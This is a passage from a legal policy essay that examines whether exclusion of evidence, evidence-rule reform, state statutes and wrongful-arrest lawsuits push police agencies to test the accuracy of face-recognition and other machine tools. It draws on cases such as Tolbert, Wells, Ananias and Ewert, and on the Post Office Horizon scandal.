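The data don't test the argument about incentives, though it is plausible. Tokson and Gentithes counted court rulings rather than searches, and police may have rushed to track phones simply because it solves crimes. They also read the 1986 statute as letting officials obtain private messages with a subpoena, which is far easier to get than a warrant, and they think the exception would protect the evidence from exclusion, but they acknowledge that officials have rarely tried this. That counts against the argument, since it suggests that officials sometimes hold back even when the exception would let them go ahead, perhaps because prosecutors fear setting a bad precedent.

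All of this is consistent with the null result from 1985. Uchida and colleagues studied ordinary warrants, for which police had to persuade a judge both before and after *Leon*. Tokson and Gentithes worry most about techniques that no judge has reviewed, where police themselves choose the old law that supposedly permits the technique. The Supreme Court extended the exception to statutes in 1987 and to precedent in 2011, so a study of warrants in 1985 could not have detected the effect they describe.

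### The case for the exception

Society wants officers to carry out warrants without second-guessing the judges who signed them. If courts exclude evidence because a judge erred, the public loses a conviction and the officer learns only that obeying the judge didn't help. The good-faith exception also gives police more reason to seek a warrant, since even a warrant that turns out to be defective protects the evidence.

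Federal courts apply the good-faith exception in more than a fifth of their suppression rulings. Some defenders also argue that courts seldom need the exception, but the count supports this only for state courts.

The law professor Nadia Banteka, whose proposal Tokson and Gentithes discuss, would drop the exception. The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, she argues, and an officer who reasonably relies on existing law has acted reasonably, so there is no violation to remedy. This approach is more candid, because courts would no longer tell defendants that police violated their rights and then do nothing about it. But because courts would consider only the officer's conduct, they would also stop deciding whether the underlying practice is constitutional. A court might hold that one detective reasonably trusted a match from an untested AI tool and leave every department in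 the state unsure whether it may use the software.

### Mistakes by the agency itself

*United States v. Wells*, a 2025 D.C. Court of Appeals case, concerned an agency that supervises people in Washington after their release from prison. Its regulations let its officers order electronic monitoring on their own authority. Over two decades they put GPS ankle monitors on tens of thousands of people, and the agency shared the locations with the police in real time. In July 2023, police investigating an armed robbery checked the time and place of the crime against the agency's location data and found Damairzio Wells, who was wearing a monitor because his officer thought he had handed in fake urine samples. The court had ruled in an earlier case that only a judge or the parole commission could order such monitoring. Prosecutors argued that the agency had reasonably believed otherwise.

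The court excluded the evidence, sorting the Supreme Court's cases into two groups. In *Leon*, *Krull*, *Evans* and *Davis*, police had relied on a roughly neutral outsider who would not be affected by the loss of evidence. In *Herring*, the police were careless, but the error was isolated and far removed from the search. The Washington agency had relied only on its own judgment, and its regulation led directly to thousands of searches. Because the agency worked closely with the police, the court expected it to care about losing evidence. Other penalties were unlikely, since nobody could sue the agency itself for damages and qualified immunity protected its officers in all but the clearest cases.

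The court compared the agency to a hiker who has a 50% chance of jumping across a ten-foot gorge. She may reasonably believe she can make it, but it would be reckless to try when there is a footbridge nearby. The agency also had a safer option, which was to ask a judge.

*Wells* makes a good argument for institutional deterrence but does not yet show it working. The court knew of only one other pending case that its ruling would affect, a tiny penalty compared with the tens of thousands of people monitored. After the earlier ruling, the city's council had passed a law giving the agency the power it had lacked. One judge dissented, reading the Supreme Court's cases as allowing exclusion only as a last resort. The decision binds only Washington's local courts.

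The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State of Minnesota v. Rebecca Julie Malecha* (2024) went further, on nearly the same facts as *Evans*. In December 2020, a judge cancelled a warrant for Malecha's arrest, but court staff never told the sheriff. Police arrested her three months later and found methamphetamine. The court excluded the drugs under the state constitution, even though the officers had done nothing wrong.

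The Minnesota Supreme Court reasoned that excluding evidence can deter carelessness by any part of government. It borrowed the point from Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Evans*, where she observed that negligence law assumes people take more care if they have to pay for carelessness. Courts and police also run the warrant database together, so it is often hard to tell who made an error. The court expected the threat of exclusion to produce "improved policies" but cited no evidence that it would.

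### Relying on a seller's accuracy claim

Appellate courts have said very little about how reliable police AI has to be, so the older cases have to serve as a guide. According to *Witness-Washing* (2025), these courts had examined police face recognition in only three decisions since a department first used it in 2001, and had not evaluated its reliability in any of them.

Suppose software matches a man to a robbery, police arrest him on the match alone, and they find an illegal gun. A court rules that the match was not probable cause. The prosecutor argues that the officers acted in good faith because the seller advertises the software as 99% accurate.

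The seller of an AI tool is a poor substitute for the magistrate in *Leon*. It profits if police believe its claim, knows nothing about the case, and has no legal power to approve an arrest. The prosecutor has a much stronger position if police took the match to a magistrate and got a warrant, even if the magistrate knew no more about the error rate than they did. Under *Leon*, officers who knowingly or recklessly mislead the judge cannot use the good-faith exception, which is one reason they can benefit from not knowing the error rate.

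The clerk in *Evans* is a closer comparison, since the police there relied on a fact supplied by an outsider. But the Supreme Court excused that error because clerks have no stake in arrests and excluding evidence wouldn't deter them. Exclusion probably would deter a software company, because police have little use for a product that loses them cases. The clerk's error also involved only one record, whereas an inflated accuracy figure affects every search that relies on the tool.

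The best comparison for a police department's matching software is the police database in *Herring*. Even if a company wrote the code, the system is the department's own, because the department chooses the software, sets the threshold and decides who reviews the candidates. Under *Herring*, evidence is admissible if the department's mistake was isolated and remote from the arrest. False matches don't meet that test, because they recur at a rate that someone could have measured and the arrest follows directly from the match.

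Searches borrowed from another agency are harder to classify. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in jail because face recognition linked her to a fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. The police there admitted to "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools. A prosecutor could liken an officer who relied on such a search to the one in *Herring*, who also relied on another agency's information. If courts accept this comparison, departments will have another reason to borrow searches instead of buying and testing their own software.

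The software's maker said after Lipps's arrest that its product requires "independent corroboration". Police can hardly claim that they reasonably relied on a seller's word if they ignored its instructions. A department's own rules can also undermine a good-faith claim. Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong* quotes the Orlando police policy, under which a face-recognition result is a lead and not probable cause for arrest. An Orlando officer who arrests someone on a match alone breaks this written rule, which makes good faith difficult to argue.

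### When skipping the test becomes systemic negligence

A decision not to test is systemic from the start because it affects every later search. Whether it is negligent depends on what a reasonable department would have done, and a police chief can point out that hardly any department tests its software under local conditions.

That excuse weakens as the department learns more. A chief who has just bought the software and read a favourable laboratory report has a fair defence. His defence is much weaker after his officers have arrested the wrong person on a false match, or after a public test has shown that his settings return a false candidate whenever the culprit isn't on file. If he keeps using the software without measuring anything, "recurring or systemic negligence" seems to describe his conduct accurately. Cost should also matter, since a large city can afford a test that a village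 force can't.

The reasoning in *Wells* supports this view. A department may reasonably believe that its software is accurate, but acting on that belief hundreds of times without testing it is harder to justify. The analogy is imperfect because running a local test takes more time and money than asking a judge, and because *Wells* was about legal authority, not accuracy. Probable cause doesn't require certainty, so even a tool with a known and substantial error rate might justify an arrest when combined with other evidence.

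Courts also have plenty of room to disagree, because *Herring* covers systemic negligence only "in some circumstances". A judge who agrees with the *Wells* dissent could excuse any department that reasonably thought it was acting lawfully.

### Changing the exception

Tokson and Gentithes want the Supreme Court to limit the exception to cases where police relied on a statute or binding precedent that specifically addresses the technique they used. Other proposals would change the exception differently, and not all of them would lead a police department to test its software.

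| Rule | What it would mean for a department with an untested tool |
|---|---|
| Reliance only on law that addresses the specific technique (Tokson and Gentithes) | It could not cite old rulings about other technology, but a statute approving the tool would protect it without any test |
| No exception for an agency's own policy (*Wells*) | It would lose evidence from unlawful arrests that its policy caused, so it would gain from any test that helped prevent them |
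| Exclusion for carelessness anywhere in government (*Malecha*) | It could not blame a state laboratory or a neighbouring force that ran the search |
| Ask only whether the officer acted reasonably (Banteka) | It might gain from ignorance, since an officer who knows of no errors looks more reasonable |
| Exception only with proof of validation | It could not use the exception until it had tested the tool |

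The last rule would reward testing most directly, because a department that had not tested its software could no longer use its ignorance as a defence. The rule would need two safeguards. The test would have to reflect the department's own images, database and staff, or departments would submit the seller's marketing material instead. Officers seeking a warrant would also have to tell the judge the results. Otherwise a department could find that its software is often wrong, continue using it, and still rely on the good-faith exception.

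Even with these safeguards, the rule would decide few cases, since state courts applied the exception in 4% of their suppression rulings. The rule's main advantage, like that of *Chimel*, is that departments could copy it into their manuals.

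## Cases in which courts excluded or admitted machine output

Courts have rarely excluded evidence because of an AI tool, so there are few chances to see how institutions respond to exclusion. One example is *State v. Tolbert*, a murder prosecution in Cleveland, Ohio, where the trial court has twice suppressed a gun that police found with the help of a facial recognition search.

### A murder case in Cleveland

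In February 2024 somebody shot Blake Story twice in the back on a Cleveland street, according to Calabrese's (2025) opinion for the state appeals court in *State v. Tolbert*. Police cameras recorded the shooting, and the gunman ran back towards an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and gait leave the area of the building and go to a shop.

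The detectives sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an intelligence office that serves many police forces. The center ran them through Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches billions of photos scraped from the internet, and sent back the name Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives learned that he was on parole and living in Apartment 1 of that building.

The search had returned at least eight photos of several people, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Tolbert. In its email, the center called him a "likely match". The report included a disclaimer instructing investigators to treat the results as leads, verify them independently and keep them out of "any court filing".

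A detective applied for a warrant the same day. He wrote in his sworn affidavit that police had "received an identification" of the suspect through the fusion center. He didn't mention face recognition, the other candidates or the disclaimer. The judge signed the warrant. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment; the gunman had worn dark Adidas clothes.

On January 9, 2025, Judge Richard McMonagle suppressed everything from the search. He compared the fusion center to an anonymous informant, and said the judge who signed the warrant would have seen a red flag if the affidavit had admitted that the information was unreliable. Prosecutors appealed five days later, writing that the ruling had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge", according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can't obtain murder conviction after judge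 throws out evidence*. Ohio prosecutors have to certify something like this before they can appeal a suppression order, so the statement is less of an admission than it sounds.

In February 2025 the appeals court refused to make the judge explain his ruling, as Law360's *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025) reported. On September 25 the court reversed the ruling because he hadn't made the findings that two legal tests require.

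Under the first test, from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant must show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the affidavit doesn't establish probable cause without it. A misleading omission can count as a false statement. Under the second test, which is Ohio's own, an officer may draw inferences but may not present an important one as a plain fact, because the judge then can't check it. The more complicated the reasoning behind the inference, the more the judge needs to see it. Calabrese and her colleagues sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the Cleveland affidavit failed either test.

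The trial court suppressed the evidence again, this time holding that a warrant application is a "court filing", a use the disclaimer ruled out. Prosecutors appealed again, arguing that the match had no bearing on probable cause. The ACLU argues that the match was the only thing in the affidavit linking the suspect to Apartment 1 rather than to the building. The appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

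The detectives may not have needed the match. They had seen the man use a front door that opens directly into Apartment 1, but the affidavit doesn't explain where the door leads. Including that detail might have saved the warrant. The easiest lesson for a police department is therefore to write fuller affidavits, which it can do without finding out how often Clearview is wrong about stills from shop cameras.

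Tolbert's lawyers asked for a *Daubert* hearing on the reliability of the software, which had supplied a suspect's name in a murder case. The court didn't hold one because prosecutors said they wouldn't present the match to the jury, so they never had to show that the software works.

### What the police did afterwards

No public evidence suggests that police around Cleveland tested the software or stopped using it after the first ruling. GovTech's *NE Ohio Police Have Facial Recognition, Policy on Using It* reported in 2025 that Cleveland police had relied on AI reports in several investigations but had no policy on them. The fusion center did have a policy, dating from January 2024, a month before the shooting, that barred the use of a match as probable cause.

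After the first suppression, a police spokesperson told The Record that the fusion center, not the police, had decided to use face recognition. The city's public safety director later said that Cleveland was "not using it right now", according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. Both statements may be true in a narrow sense if detectives send photos to the center and the center runs the software. But in that case it is hard to say whether the police or the center should pay to test the software, and each can say the other is responsible.

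News 5 Cleveland found that the fusion center ran 975 facial recognition searches in nearly six months for 158 police agencies, mostly in theft and fraud cases. Middleburg Heights, a suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 searches itself in 2025, one of which returned 284 leads. Its police chief said a match is "not evidentiary" and is used "just to give us direction". Clearview's contract with the county doesn't guarantee that the product is reliable and leaves the risk with the user.

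We can't tell from these figures whether the ruling slowed the growth of face searches, because there are no comparable figures from before January 2025. It is also early to expect much effect. One trial judge's order doesn't bind other judges, and a department has little reason to rewrite its rules while prosecutors are telling an appeals court that it did nothing wrong. A ruling by the appeals court that officers must disclose a face search would be a better test of deterrence, though even that wouldn't require anyone to measure how often the searches are wrong.

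If the gun is the murder weapon, as police believe, the software identified the right man and the court suppressed true evidence. The *Tolbert* order would then illustrate the lopsided penalty the theory predicts, which falls on the police when a search succeeds.

### A face search that failed a reliability test

A Minnesota court did examine the reliability of a face search, in *State v. Archambault* (2024). The ACLU attached the order to its Ohio brief. During the unrest after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, a man carried a television out of a clinic in Saint Paul. A sheriff's analyst ran a still from the clinic's camera through software called FaceVACS, which returned 20 booking photos. She ruled out several by eye, decided that the man was possibly Gerald Archambault, and gave his name to the police, but she didn't keep the list.

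Minnesota judges ask whether a new scientific technique is generally accepted and whether it produced reliable results in the case at hand. After a full day of evidence, Judge Andrew Gordon held that the search failed this test and suppressed the evidence about it. His order covered both the software and "the process employed here", which included the analyst's part. He wrote that the software "is designed to produce possibilities" rather than accurate results.

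The prosecution continued because someone had independently told police that Archambault was the man in the footage, and the judge found the tip sufficient for probable cause. Losing the face match therefore did the prosecutors little harm, and the ruling came four years after they filed the charge. A sheriff's office that reads the order will learn that it should keep its candidate lists and look for a second source. It has less reason to pay for testing the software, particularly since the judge objected to the purpose of such software and might not have been satisfied by a lower error rate.

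The ruling also shows that a reliability test can be a poor way to judge an investigative lead. If a list shows 20 different people, at least 19 of them are wrong, but that doesn't make it a bad list. An investigator needs to know how often the culprit is on the list and how often the analyst then picks an innocent person. Judge Gordon's order bars the output from trial, where it would be dangerous, but the sheriff can't learn from it whether the search is worth running.

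Defendants can ask for such a hearing only if they know about the search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the facial recognition search in his case, including the software's error rates. Such an order may do more to encourage validation than excluding the evidence does, because prosecutors must obtain an error rate before they can disclose it, but the only figure available may be the seller's own.

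### State laws on face matches

Several legislatures have passed laws without waiting for the courts. These laws mostly limit what police may do with a match, and their details affect whether a department benefits from testing the tool.

| State | Limit on face matches | Testing required |
|---|---|---|
| Maine (2021) | A match alone can't establish probable cause for an arrest or search | None |
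| Washington (2020) | A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause | A test in operational conditions before some uses |
| Maryland (2024) | A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause, and prosecutors can't use it as evidence at trial | None under local conditions |
| Virginia (2022) | Officers can't use a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, but a defendant can use one to help clear himself | A score of at least 98% true positives in a federal laboratory evaluation |

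A "sole basis" rule is easy to satisfy because the officer needs only one more piece of evidence. An eyewitness who picks the same face from a lineup will often supply it, although the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues suggests that such a witness is a weak check. These rules also apply equally to a tool that errs once in a thousand searches and one that errs in half of them, so a department gets no more use out of its software by testing it.

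Virginia's approach looks strictest, but because officers cannot rely on the match in the affidavit, the judge who signs the warrant may never learn that a face search started the investigation. In Cleveland, the trial court threw out the evidence because the judge who signed the warrant had not been told about the search. A law could avoid this by requiring officers to disclose the search while forbidding the judge to treat the match as grounds for the warrant.

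Virginia's accuracy standard is also weaker than it sounds, because a true-positive rate measures how often the software finds people who are in the database. Like the British software with no threshold, a tool can pass a 98% standard and still name an innocent person whenever the culprit isn't in the database.

Washington's law comes closest to requiring validation, since a test "in operational conditions" means testing the tool as the agency will use it. But the duty applies to agencies that use face recognition for decisions with legal effects on people, and a police department could argue that an investigative lead isn't a decision.

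### Breath tests in Massachusetts and New Jersey

Exclusion has a better record with the breathalysers police use on drivers. They aren't AI, but they too produce a result that hardly anyone in the courtroom can check. The important difference from a face search is that prosecutors want to show the court the result, because driving with more than a set level of alcohol is an offence in itself and the machine's reading is the simplest way to prove it.

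In *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, several hundred defendants in Massachusetts jointly challenged the state's Alcotest 9510 machines. In February 2017 the judge found that the machines were sound but that the state laboratory's method of calibrating them (adjusting and checking them against samples of known strength) was not. The laboratory had no written calibration procedure until September 2014, so as a general rule the judge excluded results from machines it had calibrated between June 2012 and that date.

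Later in 2017, defence lawyers discovered that the laboratory had withheld some 400 records of failed calibrations. The state dismissed the laboratory's head. In January 2019 the judge extended the exclusion until the laboratory had applied for accreditation by an outside body, adopted written rules for giving records to the defence, and trained its staff to follow them. That July he found that it had done so, and he readmitted results from machines certified since April 18, 2019.

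In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court called the laboratory's conduct egregious and excluded results from machines certified between June 2011 and April 2019. About 27,000 people who had pleaded guilty or been convicted could ask to reopen their cases.

This case is the closest precedent for a court requiring an institution to prove that its tool works. Three features made that possible, and police face searches lack all of them. Prosecutors needed the output in court. One laboratory certified every machine in the state, so one order reached the people who could fix the problem. The defendants also pooled their cases, which gave them enough lawyers and experts to find records that the laboratory had hidden.

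The Massachusetts case also has limits as a model. Accreditation shows that a laboratory follows sound procedures, but it doesn't by itself measure how often a machine misreads a driver at a police station. The laboratory began its reforms after a scandal and the departure of its head, so exclusion doesn't fully explain them. The process also took years, during which courts kept convicting people, some of them on results that the state could not use later.

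New Jersey's mass exclusion forced much less change. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the state's highest court considered breath-test machines that a police sergeant had allegedly calibrated without a required check using a thermometer traceable to national standards. The court held that the state hadn't proved such machines reliable, which made 20,667 tests from five counties inadmissible, and it ordered the state to notify the people affected. The police already had a validated method, so to get future results admitted they only had to follow their existing procedure, which is easier than validating a tool for the first time.

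### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. From 1984, the law required the side offering a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as burdensome and ineffective. Meeting the requirement had become something of a formality by then. In a 1993 shoplifting case, for example, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were in order.

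The repeal took effect in 2000, as the Post Office was introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

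A subpostmaster could challenge the presumption by pointing to a fault. But the fault records belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, and subpostmasters saw only a shortfall on a screen. In 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters sued together, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with the system. Parliament cleared most of the remaining victims by statute in 2024.

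The presumption contributed to the convictions, but so did the Post Office's failure to meet its duty as a prosecutor to disclose material that helped the defence. The convictions would have been much harder to obtain if it had disclosed that material. The presumption removed a reason to look for errors. As long as courts accepted the system's output, the Post Office, which knew most about the system's faults, gained nothing in court by investigating them and risked losing its prosecutions.

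In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule for criminal cases. The hard part is deciding which records should need proof. A requirement that covers every text message and till receipt would risk bringing back the formalities that discredited the old law, when people certified systems they didn't understand. A narrower rule could require error logs and test results when a conviction depends on what the software calculated.

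### Risk scores in Canadian prisons

A court can also act when an institution uses a tool's output internally. Canada's prison service used psychological and statistical tools to estimate how likely prisoners were to reoffend, and the scores could influence their security level and chances of parole. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous people. The service had known of this concern since 2000.

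In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the law by continuing to use psychological and risk assessment tools without investigating doubts about their accuracy for Indigenous prisoners. The statute that governs federal prisons requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is accurate, and the majority held that this covers test scores. Jeffrey Ewert, the Métis prisoner who brought the case, didn't have to prove that the scores were wrong. He lost his constitutional claims, partly because he hadn't shown that the tools had no rational connection to the government's aims.

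The ruling is unusually direct because the breach was the failure to check accuracy, so an institution can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't know the error rate. The judgment also applies to the prison service's everyday decisions, which excluding evidence from a criminal trial would not affect. But most institutions have no comparable duty of accuracy, and the remedy was mild. The court declared that the service had broken the law but set no deadline for the research and imposed no penalty.

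### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American federal courts can already examine AI under Rule 702 if an expert witness relies on it. It is less clear how the rule applies if nobody testifies as an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a face-recognition match but merely "pressed the button" and doesn't understand the software. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules. The committee worries that lawyers could avoid Rule 702's reliability test by presenting AI output without an expert.

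Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702's standards to machine-generated output offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party offering the output would have to show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

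The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Commenters disagreed over whether the problem exists. Some saw none yet and wanted to wait until the technology settled. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

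Commenters agreed more widely that "machine-generated" covered too much, but they divided again over whether to borrow the standards for human experts. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit models and algorithms, and wanted standards written for machines. Furman points out the drawback that AI evidence would then face one set of rules when an expert testifies and another when none does.

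The most important dispute for validation was whether courts should ever admit AI output without an expert. Those who wanted to always require one reasonably pointed out that an expert, unlike software, can answer questions. Their opponents thought unbiased validation tests could show reliability just as well. The committee compromised with a revised draft under which a party must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The revised draft also covers only artificial intelligence and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

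The explanatory note attached to the draft would put more pressure on institutions than the rule's text. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". A seller's test on clear photographs would be a poor match for a case about a blurred still. Judges should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the process, whether the training data represent the relevant population, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how the developers trained the system and prove that its error rate is low, for example with validation studies.

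On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to put the revised draft out for a new round of comment. It first wanted technologists and lawyers to examine the draft and help decide whether courts need the rule at all. The decision went to the parent committee's June 3 and 4 meeting for information, not approval. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the evidence committee was also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges about AI. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026, and LCJ, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* to begin with foundational questions about AI evidence. In May, Bloomberg Law estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that Rule 707 in any form was more than three years from taking effect.

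Waiting causes harm that the committee can't easily observe. It is looking for cases in which unreliable AI output reached a jury, but a defendant who can't tell that the output was unreliable won't bring such a case to light. The subpostmasters' convictions looked sound for years for the same reason. However, a rule written in 2026 for systems that change every few months could be out of date before a court applies it. The draft's focus on error rates and similar conditions is likely to stay relevant longer than its definition of artificial intelligence.

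Even if it were in effect, Rule 707 would not affect the Cleveland search. It governs evidence that a party presents at trial, and the federal evidence rules mostly don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant. The prosecutors in *Tolbert* avoided a reliability hearing by promising not to show the match to the jury, and federal prosecutors could do the same. The rule would have more effect on tools whose output is useful only if it reaches the jury, such as software that compares voices or estimates a car's speed from video. Their users are in the same position as the Massachusetts laboratory, which had to satisfy a judge before prosecutors could use its numbers again.

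## Lawsuits and insurance

A person arrested because of a false face match usually has no evidence to suppress but can sue for damages, so lawsuits can address errors that excluding evidence does not. How strongly they push a police department to test its software depends on whom the victim can sue, what the victim has to prove and who pays the damages.

### Suing the detective

American victims of police misconduct mostly sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. After a wrongful arrest, the victim has to show that the officer lacked probable cause, because police may lawfully arrest an innocent person on good evidence. If a judge signed a warrant, the victim generally also has to show that the officer misled the judge.

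Even an officer who violated the Constitution can avoid liability through qualified immunity unless the law was clearly established, which normally means that earlier rulings had already condemned very similar conduct. In *Qualified immunity*, a hostile account of the doctrine, Cushing quotes Judge Don Willett's complaint that officials avoid the consequences "as long as they were the first to behave badly". This can protect officers who use new technology, because courts may not yet have ruled on similar conduct. A court may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was illegal, which leaves no precedent against the next officer who does the same thing.

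Qualified immunity ends fewer lawsuits than people commonly think. *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), by UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz, covers 1,183 civil rights suits filed against police over two years in five federal districts. Defendants could have raised the defence in 979 of them, and courts dismissed 38 of those (3.9%) because of it. But the count leaves out victims who never found a lawyer. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins will think hard before taking a case about a technology that few courts have ruled on.

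In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal judge in Kentucky has so far refused to give a detective this protection. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He says that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied solely on a face match. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

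A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit this early has to assume that the plaintiff's account is true. Osorio may therefore still lose, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. One trial judge's ruling doesn't clearly establish the law for other officers, though an appeals court's ruling could. Like the state "sole basis" laws, the ruling requires only a second piece of evidence from detectives, not a test of the tool. Kilmer's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, which helps Osorio argue that Kilmer should have known better but also makes the department harder to blame.

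### Suing the city

In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable for its officers' violations of people's rights only if its own policy or custom caused them. A failure to train officers can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to those rights. To prove that, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that similar violations had already happened there. A city can't claim qualified immunity, however.

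That difference determined who still faces liability in a case from Reno, Nevada. In September 2023, face recognition at the Peppermill casino labelled Jason Killinger, a UPS driver, a "100% match" for a man banned for sleeping on the premises. Killinger had a driving licence and other documents in his name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Richard Jager, a rookie officer, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. The fingerprints showed that Killinger was not the banned man.

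The casino settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum. In March 2026, Judge Miranda Du held that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest, but let Killinger add the city as a defendant, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*. Reno had no policy on face recognition, but Jager testified that the custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses. Court filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers thought the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects. The supplier's name isn't public, so outsiders can't look up how the product performs in laboratory tests.

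Killinger's suit seems to have changed police training in Reno before any court decided the case. In September 2025, after he sued, Reno police told officers at a training session that a facial recognition match alone isn't probable cause, according to This Is Reno, a local news outlet. Jager has also attended training and says he wouldn't make the same arrest again. Widely shared body-camera footage may have embarrassed the department as much as the suit did. The claim against the city now depends on how it trained its officers, as Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The neighbouring city of Sparks doesn't seem to have been deterred. The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting* describes a deployment there amid the backlash over Reno.

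Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman jailed over a fraud in North Dakota, made a similar claim in September 2026, when she sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026), she alleges that Fargo's police had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition. She also says the detective didn't disclose that the search had used the photo on the fraudster's fake ID instead of the camera footage, and that police in neighbouring West Fargo had considered the result too weak to support charges.

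Cities like Reno and Fargo can fix this kind of weakness by writing a policy, and a Florida suit tests whether a policy is enough. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's, and a facial recognition search led them to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles away. In the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), Dillon alleges that an officer showed a photo lineup to a witness who hadn't seen the crime. He also says the officer didn't tell the judge that a search of licence-plate reader records had found no sign of his vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The city later promoted the officer to corporal.

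The software had given Dillon a similarity score of 93%. The score measures how close two mathematical descriptions of faces are, not the probability that they show the same person. Jacksonville Beach had a written order that results are "strictly investigative leads", but Dillon alleges that it didn't tell officers how to judge an image's quality, what other evidence to get, how to build a lineup around a match, or what to tell a judge. If the court accepts the order as sufficient, other cities can protect themselves by copying that one sentence. If it doesn't, they will have to write longer policies, which would be an improvement but still wouldn't require anyone to measure the software's accuracy.

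Dillon lists years of wrongful arrests and lawsuits elsewhere to show that the police knew the danger. Each publicised suit makes it harder for the next city to claim it did not know, although courts usually give more weight to violations by the same department. But the deliberate indifference standard also gives departments a reason not to measure error rates, because a chief who found a high rate and kept using the tool would have created the plaintiff's best evidence.

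Of these claims, the closest to a failure to validate was against the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs the search system. Dillon alleged that the office did no internal audits of accuracy. At least 196 agencies had access to the system in 2022, and it handles more than 8,000 searches a month. The office told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful*, 2026) that its training makes clear that results are "never 'matches'" and that liability "rests solely" with an officer who treats them as proof. The sheriff, whose office is best placed to test the software, is no longer named as a defendant in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

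### Suing the seller

One company's test could serve thousands of buyers, so holding sellers liable would be an efficient way to get tools tested. But Section 1983 applies only to people acting with government authority, so a victim usually has to sue a software company under state law, for instance for negligence or a defective product. The company will respond that it sold its tool as a source of leads and that the police ignored its warnings. None of the four suits just described is against the company that made the software.

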